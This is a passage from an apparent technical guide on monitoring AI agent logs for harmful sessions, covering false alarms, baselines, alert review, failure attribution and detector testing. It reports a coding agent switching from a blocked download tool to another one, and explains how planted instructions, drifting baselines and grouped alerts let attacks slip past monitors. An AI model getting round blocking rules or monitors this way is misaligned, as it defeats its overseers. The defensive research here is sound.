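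In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official site with `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. When a rule blocked that, the agent tried several variations and then switched to `bitsadmin`, which attackers also often misuse. The episode took about ten minutes. Harmless agents now routinely show this kind of persistence, which security analysts used to treat as a sign of a skilled person at the keyboard. In another case, an add-on for Claude Code used a PowerShell command to decrypt browser data while automating a browser.

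These were false alarms if the rule is supposed to find intruders. But an agent that decrypts stored passwords is risky whoever started it, and Sophos thinks some of the rules should keep blocking such actions. Before deploying a detector, a company has to decide whether it should find intruders or risky actions. Otherwise, its reviewers will label identical sessions differently. Sophos reports only shares of alerts, not how many agents triggered none, so its data don't yield a false-alarm rate either.

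### The 66.7% figure

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate for agent logs. The study fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter security language model to classify OpenTelemetry traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly and was then tested on 15 benign and 15 malicious traces.

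| | Model said benign | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign traces** | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Malicious traces** | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The 66.7% false-positive rate comes from the model calling 10 of 15 benign traces malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 42% to 85%. Worse, the model called a larger share of the benign traces malicious (67%) than of the malicious ones (60%). If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, it flagged all 30 traces, so either way its verdicts were no use for identifying the attacks.

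The model rejected several benign workflows, including one in which an agent queried a database, produced a PDF and emailed the report, which it classified as data exfiltration. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the training data was about attacks, and he attributes the model's tendency to treat any series of steps as a threat to this imbalance. His explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it. He only proposes retraining on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces. The 90% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's list of sources, in which about 24% of the 80,851 examples concern helpfulness or factual accuracy. It may refer only to the workflow traces.

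Del Rosario tested whether better instructions would help. A longer prompt told the model that most company workflows are benign and gave the same report workflow as an example. The results didn't change at all. He concludes that prompting can't overcome this kind of training. One prompt and 30 traces are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the shop still shouldn't count on instructions to fix a judge that flags everything.

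Del Rosario's model is a classifier trained largely on examples of attacks, with few examples of normal work. A baseline learned from the shop's own sessions would contain the report workflow thousands of times, so the 66.7% figure is weak evidence about detectors that learn a baseline.

### Why anomaly detectors struggled outside the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few network operators used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research and good published results. They argued mainly that machine learning works best when it has to find more of what it has already seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to find activity unlike its training data. The detector treats that data as a complete description of normal activity and everything else as suspect, but no sample of real traffic is complete.

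Sommer and Paxson also argued that mistakes do unusual harm in this field. A bad recommendation does an online bookshop almost no harm, whereas every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can ruin a company. Network traffic also varies enormously from hour to hour, even when nothing is wrong. An operator who learns that some activity is unusual still doesn't know whether it is harmful or what to do about it, a problem they called a semantic gap. Researchers also had few realistic datasets on which to test their detectors.

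The consequences of mistakes and the rarity of attacks are as much a problem for agents as for networks, as the calculations above show, but how much of a problem variety poses depends on the agent. A support agent with five tools and a few kinds of ticket behaves far more regularly than a whole company's network traffic, and TraceAegis did well on agents with fixed workflows of this kind. A coding agent that invents new commands whenever one fails is about as unpredictable as the networks Sommer and Paxson had in mind.

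Agents differ most from networks in the semantic gap, which is narrower for agents because their logs contain text, but still hasn't closed. A judge can read why the customer wanted the export, which nobody could learn from a list of network packets. But Snowflake's detector also read the text, and 561 of its 610 alerts concerned authorised work. The missing fact was usually whether somebody had permission, which logs often don't record.

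Sommer and Paxson still saw uses for anomaly detection. They advised people to give a detector a narrow task, understand why it works on that task, and limit the harm from its mistakes. For the shop, that means watching for improper exports and misdirected refunds before trying to detect strange behaviour in general.

### Where the false alarms come from

An agent with little history causes false alarms because its baseline is incomplete. The shop can estimate how incomplete it is with a method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If n₁ kinds of session have occurred exactly once among n sessions, the chance that the next session is of a new kind is about n₁/n. Suppose a new agent has handled 200 tickets, and 8 sequences of calls have occurred once each. Then about 4% of its next sessions will contain a sequence that isn't in the baseline. If those sessions are harmless, a detector that flags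 every new sequence will have a false-alarm rate of at least about 4%. The shop can recompute the ratio each day and switch on the alarms when it is low enough.

Some agents don't exist long enough to build up a history. A company may create an agent for one task and delete it an hour later. If the software gives each of these agents a new identifier and the detector keeps a separate baseline for each identifier, the detector will treat every action as new. It then has to keep a baseline for the agent's role or for the template the company used to create it.

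New tools can change which detector works best. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors and then lowered what they call tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test whose tool also occurred in training. When coverage fell to about 50%, the ranking of the detectors began to reverse, and the one that had looked best on familiar tools became one of the worst. One of these detectors, a neural network that reads tool names in order, replaces any unfamiliar name with a special marker. The marker never occurred in training, so the network had not learned how to handle it. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names in the training data with the marker removed the reversal for this network. But thresholds chosen on the training data also failed when the tools changed, so a shop that adds an `issue_voucher` tool should expect to set its threshold again.

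Changing the underlying model can have the same effect, even when the detector still ranks sessions well. Suppose the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve and the shop has set its threshold so that 0.01% of them exceed it. If a new model writes slightly longer messages and every score rises by half a standard deviation, AUROC stays the same because the order of the sessions hasn't changed. But the false-alarm rate rises to 0.06%, so the reviewers get six times as many false alarms.

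Rare legitimate tasks are the hardest cause of false alarms to remove. The accountant's yearly export will still be rare however much training data is collected. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, describes an extreme case. An agent and a harmless program ran the same script, in the same shell, with the same pattern of connections, and differed only in the remote service they contacted. A rule based on behaviour alone has to flag both or neither, whatever the threshold. Because an agent acts with its user's rights and at its user's request, the paper argues that the right question is whether someone has authorised it, which depends on identity and policy.

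### A threshold that reviewers can keep up with

The simplest way to set a threshold is to start from the number of alerts people can review. One reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. The shop can then choose the threshold that the scores of about 96 of every 100,000 sessions exceeded in the past month.

If 10 sessions a day are harmful and the detector raises 96 alerts, precision can't exceed 10/96, or about 10%, however good the detector is. For half its alerts to be correct, the shop could raise at most 20 a day. The higher threshold would lower recall, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the sessions that the detector no longer flags. The random sample of unflagged sessions suggested earlier would help to estimate recall, but with one harmful session in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 a day would contain one only about every ten days.

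A fixed threshold is better than a daily quota. A detector that flagged the 96 strangest sessions every day would raise 96 alerts even when nothing was wrong, and would miss more than half of the bad sessions if an attack produced 200 in one day. With a fixed threshold, the number of alerts can vary from day to day, so an unusual number is also a warning.

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If a review costs c and catching a harmful session saves L, an alert is worth reading when its chance of being correct is above c/L. Suppose a five-minute review costs $5 and the average harmful session costs the shop $1,000 if nobody stops it. The break-even precision is then 0.5%. The detector with a precision of 0.9% would cost about $5,000 a day in reviews and save up to $9,500, so on these estimates the shop should hire the ten reviewers.

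The calculation assumes reviewers will read the thousandth alert as carefully as the first, but the experience of Axelsson's operators suggests they won't. He also mentions old advice to burglars to approach an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly send the shop dozens of strange but harmless tickets before the harmful one. So the shop should cap the number of alerts per reviewer, even when the calculation favours more.

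A language-model judge can reduce the number of alerts before people read them. If a judge keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the 1,009 daily alerts shrink to about 109, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%. To reach 50% precision, the judge would have to dismiss more than 99% of the false alarms. Judges don't seem to be that good yet. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models flagged many benign events in system logs as possible attacks. The models' explanations suggest that they were reacting to odd names and high volumes of activity. These also raise a session's score in a statistical detector, so the two stages will tend to make the same mistakes.

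### Separate baselines with a common fallback

Separate baselines for each agent and type of task prevent some false alarms, but they leave less data for each baseline, which makes new agents harder to judge. A compromise is to start every agent with the baseline of its role and let its own history gradually take over. For a step such as an export after an account lookup, the shop can estimate

p = (x + k q) / (n + k),

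where n is the number of the agent's own lookups, x is how many of them led to an export, q is the share for the whole role, and k sets how long the role's history continues to count. Let q be 0.5% and k be 100. An agent that has made 50 lookups and no exports has p = 0.33%, so its first export scores 8.2 bits, close to the 7.6 bits for the role as a whole. After 5,000 lookups without an export, the first one scores 13.3 bits. The same action counts as stranger when the agent has a long record of never doing it.

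An attacker who takes over an agent on its first day benefits from this leniency. Short-lived agents always get it, so the shop should give them narrower permissions to compensate.

Separate thresholds need even more data than separate baselines. An agent with 500 sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would raise one false alarm every 20 days, so the shop would need months to find out whether the threshold was right. False alarms also add up across agents, and allowing 30 agents three each per day would take up the reviewer's entire day. An easier approach is to convert each agent's score into a rank among past sessions of the same kind and set one threshold on the ranks.

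### Grouping alerts and checking authorisation

Many alerts have the same cause. Codex's attempts to install Python produced a row of blocked commands, but an analyst needs to investigate them only once. Snowflake similarly combines its findings into one result per session, even when the detector reads a long session in several parts. The shop could also group alerts across sessions. If it releases version 3.3 of the support agent on Monday morning and 600 sessions then contain the same unfamiliar step, the release is the likely cause.

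Grouping alerts can hide an attack. If one of those 600 sessions is an attack and a reviewer reads only 5 before closing the group, the chance that she has read it is less than 1%. An attacker who knows that a release is coming could wait for it. The shop can reduce this risk by grouping only alerts that match in every respect that matters, such as the tool, the agent's version and the kind of recipient. For example, it should never group an export to an outside address with one to the audit folder.

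Knowing which work was authorised could reduce false alarms more than any of these measures. In Snowflake's review, a perfect register of approved work would have cleared all 561 authorised sessions and left 49 alerts. At least 21 of those were real, so precision would have been at least 43%. But the register has to be nearly complete. If it covered 90% of the authorised sessions, 105 alerts would remain and precision would fall to about 20%. At half coverage, precision would be about 6%.

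Snowflake also ran its two-stage detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack the company's systems as part of their job. The detector found potentially risky activity by all of them, but issued no alerts once it took the permitted scope of their tests into account. This spares many people unnecessary questions, but an employee who used the tests as cover for a real theft would benefit from the same exception. An approval should therefore name the agent, the action, the data and an end date. For the shop, a safe entry is "the accountant may export all records to the audit folder until 31 January". Without the folder and the date, the entry would also allow exports by a thief who had stolen her password. Someone has to write these entries and delete them when they expire, which replaces some of the work saved on alerts.

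### Responses that match the evidence

An alert doesn't have to stop the agent. The cheaper a response is when the alarm is false, the lower its threshold can be.

| Situation at the shop | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly unusual session, nothing irreversible | Keep the full log for longer | Storage |
| High score, actions can be undone | A reviewer reads the session within a day | Five minutes of her time |
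| High score, next call is an export or an email to a new address | Hold that call until someone approves it | A customer waits |
| Very high score, or alarms from two different kinds of detector | Stop the agent and withdraw its credentials | Work stops on every open ticket |

*Detecting Shadow AI* treats high precision as a basic requirement because false alarms can affect employees as well as analysts. An analyst loses a few minutes to a false alarm, but a notice that an employee has to acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. A detector that did this at every software build would lose its users' trust within a day. Sophos similarly lets some of its rules block and runs others silently, though it still counts the silent hits as evidence.

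The c/L rule applies to each row separately. If holding an export for ten minutes costs the shop $2 and the theft of its customer records would cost $50,000, an export is worth holding if it has at least a 0.004% chance of being harmful. That would justify holding every export. But if 0.5% of sessions contain an export, someone would have to approve 500 exports a day, and after a week she would approve them without looking. The shop can use its register of approved work to release most exports automatically, so that she reviews only the few that match no entry.

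Asking the user to confirm takes less effort than asking a reviewer, but it is a weak check if the user wrote the malicious request or doesn't understand the danger. In the attack on Magentic-One, the agent warned the user about the program, and the user told it to go ahead.

### Relearning without absorbing the attack

A baseline that never changes will produce more and more false alarms as the shop adds tools, policies and products. Updating it continuously can cause missed anomalies instead. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, notes that statistical baselines are good at catching sudden changes but may become less sensitive to abnormal behaviour that persists, because the baseline comes to include it.

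The support agent shows how fast this can happen. Suppose exports normally follow 0.5% of account lookups, and a planted instruction in the shop's case notes raises this to 5%. The detector flags any step with more than 5 bits of surprise, which means a probability below about 3.1%. If the baseline is the average over a moving window of W days, the share of exports in it after d days is

0.5% + 4.5% × d/W,

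which passes 3.1% when d is about 0.58 W. With a window of 90 days, the alarms stop after about 52 days. With a window of a week they stop after four days, and with a window of 24 hours they stop after 14 hours. In each case the exports continue. A short window adapts quickly to a new product and just as quickly to a theft, which is why Sharif's draft standard asks for a short and a long baseline side by side.

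Relearning the baseline on a schedule lets people review each change before it takes effect. The shop can keep its baseline fixed for a month, build a new one from recent sessions, and list the steps that would have raised an alarm under the old baseline but not under the new one. If `issue_voucher` is on the list because the shop introduced vouchers, someone can approve it in a minute. If exports are on the list and nobody can explain why, the shop has found either an attack or a process it didn't know about. The shop should also follow this procedure as soon as it adds a tool, changes the underlying model or rewrites the agent's instructions, because waiting until the end of the month would cause weeks of avoidable false alarms.

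The shop also has to decide what to do with flagged sessions that nobody has reviewed. If it adds them all to the new training data, the detector may learn to treat an attack as normal. If it leaves them all out, the detector never learns the new but legitimate behaviour that caused most of the alarms, and it will raise the same false alarms next month. A reasonable compromise is to review a few sessions from each group and include only the groups that pass, though this could still let in a single bad session among hundreds of good ones. One bad export among 600 sessions would hardly affect a detector that relies on counts, but a detector that treats any step seen once as familiar would no longer flag it.

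## Explaining an alert to the person who must act on it

A reviewer who has five minutes for an alert can't spend them working out why the detector raised it. She needs to know which step was unusual, which baseline it departed from, what evidence she can look up, and what harm might follow if the alarm is right. Suppose the shop's detector flags session B, in which the agent emailed a refund number to an address from the ticket instead of the one in the account record. A bare alert would look like this:

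> Session ticket-4502. Anomaly score 6.6. Threshold 5.0.

The reviewer would have to read the whole session and guess which of the four calls produced the score. A usable alert for the same session is based on the same score.

| What she needs | Alert |
|---|---|
| **Step** | Step 4 of 4, `send_email`, ticket 4502 |
| **Departure and baseline** | The recipient's address came from the ticket. In 990 of 1,000 past refund sessions with agent version 3.2, it came from the account record. |
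| **Evidence** | The sentence in the ticket that contains the new address; the address on file; links to both log entries |
| **Likely consequence** | A stranger may have the refund number. The refund itself went to the right account. |
| **Similar cases** | Reviewers cleared all 10 earlier sessions of this kind, mostly customers who had lost access to a mailbox. |
| **Next check** | Ring the customer on the number in her account record. |

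A program can fill in the first three rows from the log if it has stored which field each data-flow edge carries. It can't get the consequence from the baseline, so someone at the shop has to write one for each tool. The row of similar cases can only be filled in if reviewers record their verdicts. Recording them is worth the effort because a reviewer may read "10 in 1,000" as an accusation until they learn that all ten were harmless.

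### What each kind of explanation can hide

The alert above combines a count with a path through the graph. Other detectors produce other kinds of explanation, and each kind can mislead in a different way.

| Explanation | For session B | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broken rule** | "Confirmations go to the address on file" | The exact condition that failed | The rule may be out of date or omit a legitimate exception. |
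| **Rare transition** | None, since the order of calls is normal | How often a step has followed another | Rare looks like dangerous, and the harmful step may be a common one. |
| **Path in a graph** | Ticket → address → `send_email` | Where a value came from and what it affected | Matching text may be a coincidence, and an edge doesn't prove that the agent relied on the data. |
| **Highlighted words** | The new address in the ticket | Where to look in a long text | The colours don't show why a word matters. |
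| **Language model's account** | "The agent followed an instruction planted in the ticket" | How the evidence might fit together | The model can write an equally convincing account of a harmless session. |

A reviewer can check a rule, a count or a path against the log in a minute or two. Rules are the easiest to read, including those that a language model writes in TraceAegis, but the reviewer must still judge whether the rule itself is right. The last two kinds are harder to check, but they suit free text, where no rule or count applies.

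### How XG-Guard highlights words

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced XG-Guard, one of the methods in the SAIGuard comparison. Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard trains only on normal groups, but it also scores individual words, because an attack may occupy a few words of an otherwise normal reply and barely change the reply's embedding.

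1. A language model computes an embedding of each agent's whole reply and another of each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). XG-Guard adds the reply's embedding to each word's to give the word some context.
2. A graph neural network mixes in information from the agent's neighbours. XG-Guard then adds the original embeddings back, so that an attacker's reply doesn't blend into the replies around it.
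3. XG-Guard averages the results over all agents. This gives the theme of the conversation, with one version for replies and one for words.
4. An agent's reply score is the distance of its reply from the reply theme. Its word score is the average distance of its words from the word theme.
5. XG-Guard standardises both scores and combines them:

s = s_reply + Cov(s_reply, s_word) × s_word.

The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to be high for the same agents and negative when they disagree. In the shop's group of four, suppose D's reply is the outlier, so the standardised reply scores are −0.58 for A, B and C and 1.73 for D. If the word scores are the same, the covariance is 1 and D's total is 3.46. If the word scores single out A instead, the covariance is −0.33. D still has the highest total, 1.92, and A has the lowest, −1.15. (The example standardises the scores within one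 conversation. XG-Guard standardises them with the mean and standard deviation of a batch of conversations, then computes the covariance for each conversation separately.)

XG-Guard learns to place each agent close to the theme of its own conversation and far from the theme of another conversation picked at random. The table shows its AUROC with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the four layouts.

| Attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard (trained on labelled attacks) |
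|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tool attack | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Memory attack, common sense | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

XG-Guard performs nearly as well as the detector with labels, although it too always flagged three agents, the correct number. Better detection doesn't always bring a similar gain in safety. The average success rate of prompt injection attacks on common-sense questions was 22.5% with XG-Guard and 24.3% with BlindGuard. For memory attacks on the same questions, the rates were 2% with XG-Guard and 14% with BlindGuard.

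To explain an alert, XG-Guard gives each word the score

e = Cov(s_reply, s_word) × (distance of the word from the word theme),

and colours the words with high scores. This shows how much a word contributed to the word part of the total. In the case where D scored 3.46, half of the total came from the reply score, which the coloured words don't explain.

A negative covariance causes a worse problem because it reverses the order, giving the lowest explanation scores to the words furthest from the theme and the highest to the most ordinary words. This may not be rare. On tool attacks in the tree layout, Pan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 with replies alone, 0.48 with a plain average of the reply and word scores, and almost 1.00 with the covariance. The word scores must therefore have pointed to the wrong agents quite often in the plain-average version.

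The main text of the paper tests the explanations only by showing examples with coloured highlighting. In some, XG-Guard highlighted sensible phrases, such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". In others it also highlighted punctuation marks, which the researchers attribute to the language model storing information about nearby words in a punctuation mark's embedding. A few examples can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often. The high AUROC doesn't measure that either, because it covers only whether XG-Guard found the right agents.

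### Finding the cause of a failure

Even a perfect explanation of a score may not identify what went wrong. Suppose the support agent opens account 90271 instead of 90217, finds no double payment there, and still requests a refund six times, and the payment service rejects every request. The detector flags the retries, and an explanation that points to them is correct. But the mistake to correct is the account lookup, because the customer still wouldn't have had her money if the agent had stopped after one request.

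Wang and colleagues treat deciding whether a session is abnormal (anomaly detection) as a separate task from finding the agent or step responsible for a known failure (failure diagnosis). *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a root cause may look plausible at first because its effects appear only several steps later, so a detector that flags the strangest step may well flag a symptom rather than the cause.

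*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of the step to look for. A mistake by agent i at step t is a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. In the example, the cause is the lookup.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these through discussion. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was the best way to identify the agent, and was right in 53.5% of cases. The best way to identify the step was to go through the log step by step and stop at the first mistake, which was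 right in 14.2% of cases.

Two papers from October 2026 report much better results at identifying the step that caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts from the visible failure and traces the flow of information backwards. A language model then goes forwards through the relevant steps and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. EMFA looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have let the run succeed.

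Jin and colleagues' system, ReCast, uses the internal activations of a language model reading the log to rank steps by how likely they are to have caused the failure. It learns to do this from 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs. The ranking gives an investigator a place to start but doesn't explain why a step is suspect.

| Method | Correct step, hand-built system | Correct step, generated systems |
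|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step (2026) | 19% | 32% |
| ReCast (2026) | 33% | 45% |
| EMFA (2026) | 33% | 50% |

The GPT-4o figures are for tests in which the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task. The hand-built system's logs run to as many as 130 steps, while the generated systems' logs have at most 10, so guessing does much better on the generated ones. Newer models have roughly doubled the accuracy of the original procedure, and the new methods raise it further. The best methods still name the wrong step in two-thirds of the hand-built system's logs. There are only 58 of those logs, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 46%.

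EMFA identified the right agent more often, in 74% of the hand-built system's failures and 67% of the others. Its accuracy also depends on the underlying model. On the generated systems, it identified the right step in 50% of cases with GPT-4o and 40% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

ReCast reached 91% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but only after training on other tasks from the same benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Luna already reached 64% there with the step-by-step procedure. Some of the benchmark's runs contain an error that its makers inserted. *BLADE* (2026) describes removing metadata that reveals where those errors are, and anyone using the benchmark should do the same.

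Looking for a single step to blame may also be a mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of failures whose cause is open to interpretation, with expert labels from several perspectives. In the refund example, one expert might blame the lookup and another the lack of a check that would have stopped a refund when there was no double payment, and the shop could fix either.

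The shop can get firmer evidence by changing a suspected step and running the session again. DoVer, a system described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, edits a message, instruction or plan and reruns everything after it. The shop would have to use a test copy of its payment service, and should also rerun the session unchanged. If the unchanged session succeeds in 60% of reruns, one success after the edit is only weak evidence that the edited step caused the failure.

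Until attribution improves, its results are more useful in aggregate. In the hand-built system, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were wrong about many individual cases. The shop could use attribution to decide which agent or tool to improve first, but it shouldn't let a reviewer close a case based only on one named step.

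### Fluent explanations of false alarms

A language model can explain a correct alert accurately, but its explanation of a false alarm can be just as persuasive. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* provides evidence of both. It tested five language models from 2025 on its benchmark, AuditBench, which has 51 scenarios of attacks and harmless activity in operating-system logs.

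Another model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with a description of the real attack. The averages ranged from 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was an attack to 4.64 for explaining lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one machine to another. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations, and the model's scores were within one point of theirs in 93% of cases. The explanations of true attacks therefore seem fairly accurate, though the check was small.

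But these scores cover only the attacks that the models correctly identified. GPT-5 scored a perfect 5.00 for explaining lateral movement, yet it found only 2 of the 24 instances in the logs that the researchers had condensed into one line per event. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all five attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless pieces of log (80%), while GPT-5 detected the same five attacks and flagged 12 harmless pieces.

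The models also gave reasons for their false alarms. The researchers examined 19 that at least four of the five models had raised, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, called the name of a scheduled task, `clear_logs`, the "most damning evidence", though the task was part of harmless activity. But four of the 19 involved actions that a security team might reasonably want to investigate, such as disabling integrity checks.

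A persuasive account is evidence for an alarm only if the model writes such accounts less often for false alarms. Suppose 8% of the shop's alerts are correct, and its judge writes a convincing account for 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the others. The chance that an alert with a convincing account is correct is

0.08 × 0.95 / (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.90) = 8.4%,

hardly more than before. Now suppose a reviewer rings the customer, and the customer denies having given the new address. If that happens in 80% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones, the chance rises to 58%. The judge's account is still useful if it leads her to make the call.

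An explanation can also describe the session accurately but give the wrong reason for the alert. If the detector raised the alert because of where an address came from, but the judge writes about the customer's angry tone, a reviewer may decide the anger is harmless and clear the alert without checking the address. The program should therefore give the judge the step and the deviation from normal behaviour that produced the score, and print both separately from the judge's explanation.

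### Testing explanations

An explanation is faithful if the evidence it cites is what raised the score. The shop can test this by removing that evidence and scoring the session again. If f is the detector, τ the session and τ′ the session without the cited evidence, the drop is

Δ = f(τ) − f(τ′).

In session B, replacing the address from the ticket with the one on file lowers the score from 6.6 bits to 0.01. An explanation that attributes the score to the word "urgent" is wrong about the detector if removing that word leaves the score at 6.6.

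The shop should compare each drop in score with the drop from removing the same amount of randomly chosen material. For XG-Guard, it could delete the five most strongly coloured words from a flagged reply and, separately, five random ones. If both deletions lower the score equally, the colours don't identify the words that mattered most to the score. Replacing evidence with a typical value is usually better than deleting it, because a session with a missing step is itself unusual and may get a high score for that reason. If the detector is a language-model judge, the shop needs to have it score each version several times.

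An alert can pass this test and still be wrong. The alert about the customer who lost access to her mailbox would pass, and so would the one about the thief, because the address raised the score in both.

Only an experiment with reviewers can show whether an explanation helps them. The shop could take past alerts whose outcome it knows and randomly give each reviewer some with only a score and some with an explanation as well. It should measure the time per alert, and the share of correct decisions separately for real attacks and false alarms. Suppose explanations raise the share of real attacks that reviewers confirm from 80% to 95%, but also raise the share of false alarms they confirm from 20% to 40%. Among 100 alerts, 8 of them real, the reviewers would catch about one more attack and wrongly act on about 18 more harmless sessions. They might also be faster, but only because they had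 stopped checking.

In such an experiment, the shop would need about 200 decisions with each kind of alert to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% correct. It would need more if a few reviewers made all the decisions.

None of the works cited so far appears to report a study of this kind for agent logs, although one may exist elsewhere. The two researchers who rated explanations for AuditBench judged their accuracy, not whether they helped anyone decide. Wang and colleagues describe XAgen, a debugging tool that combines an interactive view of the log with a language model's suggestions and human feedback, but their description does not compare people working with and without it.

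The shop could collect some of this evidence during ordinary work. For a random tenth of its alerts, the software could show the reviewer the step and the log entries and ask for a provisional verdict before displaying the judge's account. If her verdicts rarely change after she reads the account, it isn't worth producing. If they change often, later checks with customers will show whether they changed for the better.

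## Testing a detector before relying on it

Reviewers can judge a detector's alerts only once it is running. Before the shop lets a detector hold refunds or stop agents, it needs to estimate how many harmful sessions the detector will catch and how many harmless ones it will flag. The estimate has to hold for tickets, software versions and underlying models that weren't in the training data.

### Dividing sessions by task, date and underlying model

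The shop should keep whole types of ticket out of training, such as all complaints about late parcels, and test the detector on those. Setting aside a random fifth of all sessions is the easiest way to get test data, but the same tasks then appear in both the training and test data. This overlap inflated the AUROC of Zavrak's detector.

The detector should also be trained on older sessions and tested on newer ones. Suppose a thief sent the shop 40 nearly identical tickets in one week of May. A random 80/20 split would put about 32 of them in the training data, and a detector trained with labels would easily recognise the other 8. In real use, it would have to catch the first ticket without having seen any of the others. A detector that learns only from normal sessions has a similar problem. If the shop introduced a voucher tool in July and the training data includes sessions from August,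 the test won't show the false alarms that the tool caused when it was new.

A detector may learn one model's habits, which is the reason for dividing by underlying model. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 sessions from agents driven by six models. Half of the sessions contained a backdoor, meaning hidden misbehaviour that a trigger sets off. For each model, Sanna trained a detector on 160 sessions, using 51 features such as delays, tool counts and output sizes. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on new sessions from the same model but 49.2%, no better than guessing, on sessions from the other five.

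Features based on timing varied most between models. Sanna concedes that some of this variation may come from the providers' servers rather than the models, but a shop that changes provider would have the same problem. Training one detector on all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, raised accuracy to 90.6%. This doesn't help when the shop switches to a model that was missing from the training data. The shop should therefore run a few hundred test tickets through a new model before the switch and measure false alarms on those.

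The shop can test new ticket types, new months and new models separately, because holding back all three at once would leave little data. For the main test, it might train the detector on January to June, set the threshold on July and measure results on August and September. It can then repeat the test with one ticket type missing from the training data, and again with one underlying model missing. Comparing each result with the main one shows which kind of change the detector handles worst.

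The shop should use the final test data only once. If it checks the result, adjusts the detector and checks again, it gradually fits the detector to the test. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) followed this rule in *DriftNet* with a small neural network that looks for prompt injections in recorded sessions. They compared 20 configurations on separate validation data, then ran the chosen one on the test data once.

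### Enough harmless sessions, and a fixed false-alarm rate

Test data should contain mostly harmless sessions, because precision and F1 both depend on the proportion of harmful ones. Sanna's detector had a precision of 92.9% when half the sessions contained a backdoor. If only 1% of 10,000 daily sessions contained one, as in Sanna's example, the detector would raise about 93 correct alarms and 703 false ones, a precision of 12%.

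Reproducing the real mix of harmful and ordinary sessions is impractical when harm is very rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a test set with 50 harmful sessions would need 500,000 sessions. The shop can instead measure the false-alarm rate on a large sample of ordinary sessions and the detection rate on a smaller collection of attacks, then calculate precision from those two rates and the share of sessions it expects to be harmful.

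The ordinary sessions must include the strange ones, such as the accountant's yearly export. Removing them as "noise" would remove the likeliest false alarms. It also helps to report false alarms separately for each kind of harmless session. DriftNet flagged 2.9% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks, and none of 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted an injection. (With 218 sessions, the true rate for resisted attacks could still be as high as about 1.4%.)

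The shop should then report recall at a false-alarm rate that its reviewers can afford. F1 on balanced data can favour the wrong detector, as in this invented comparison:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 95% | 70% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 10% | 0.1% |
| **F1, half of the sessions harmful** | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| **False alarms a day, 100,000 sessions** | About 10,000 | About 100 |
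| **Harmful sessions caught a day, out of 10** | 9.5 | 7 |

A has the better F1, but the shop could use only B. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds to give 0.1% false alarms and then compare recall. The thresholds have to be chosen on data outside the test, because a threshold chosen on the test sessions will give exactly the desired rate on those sessions but probably a different rate on next month's.

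The false-alarm rate and recall both need a margin of error. Ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. If the detector catches 40 of 50 attacks, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. Running the same attack 50 times doesn't count as 50 attacks, since the detector will probably catch nearly all of the runs or hardly any.

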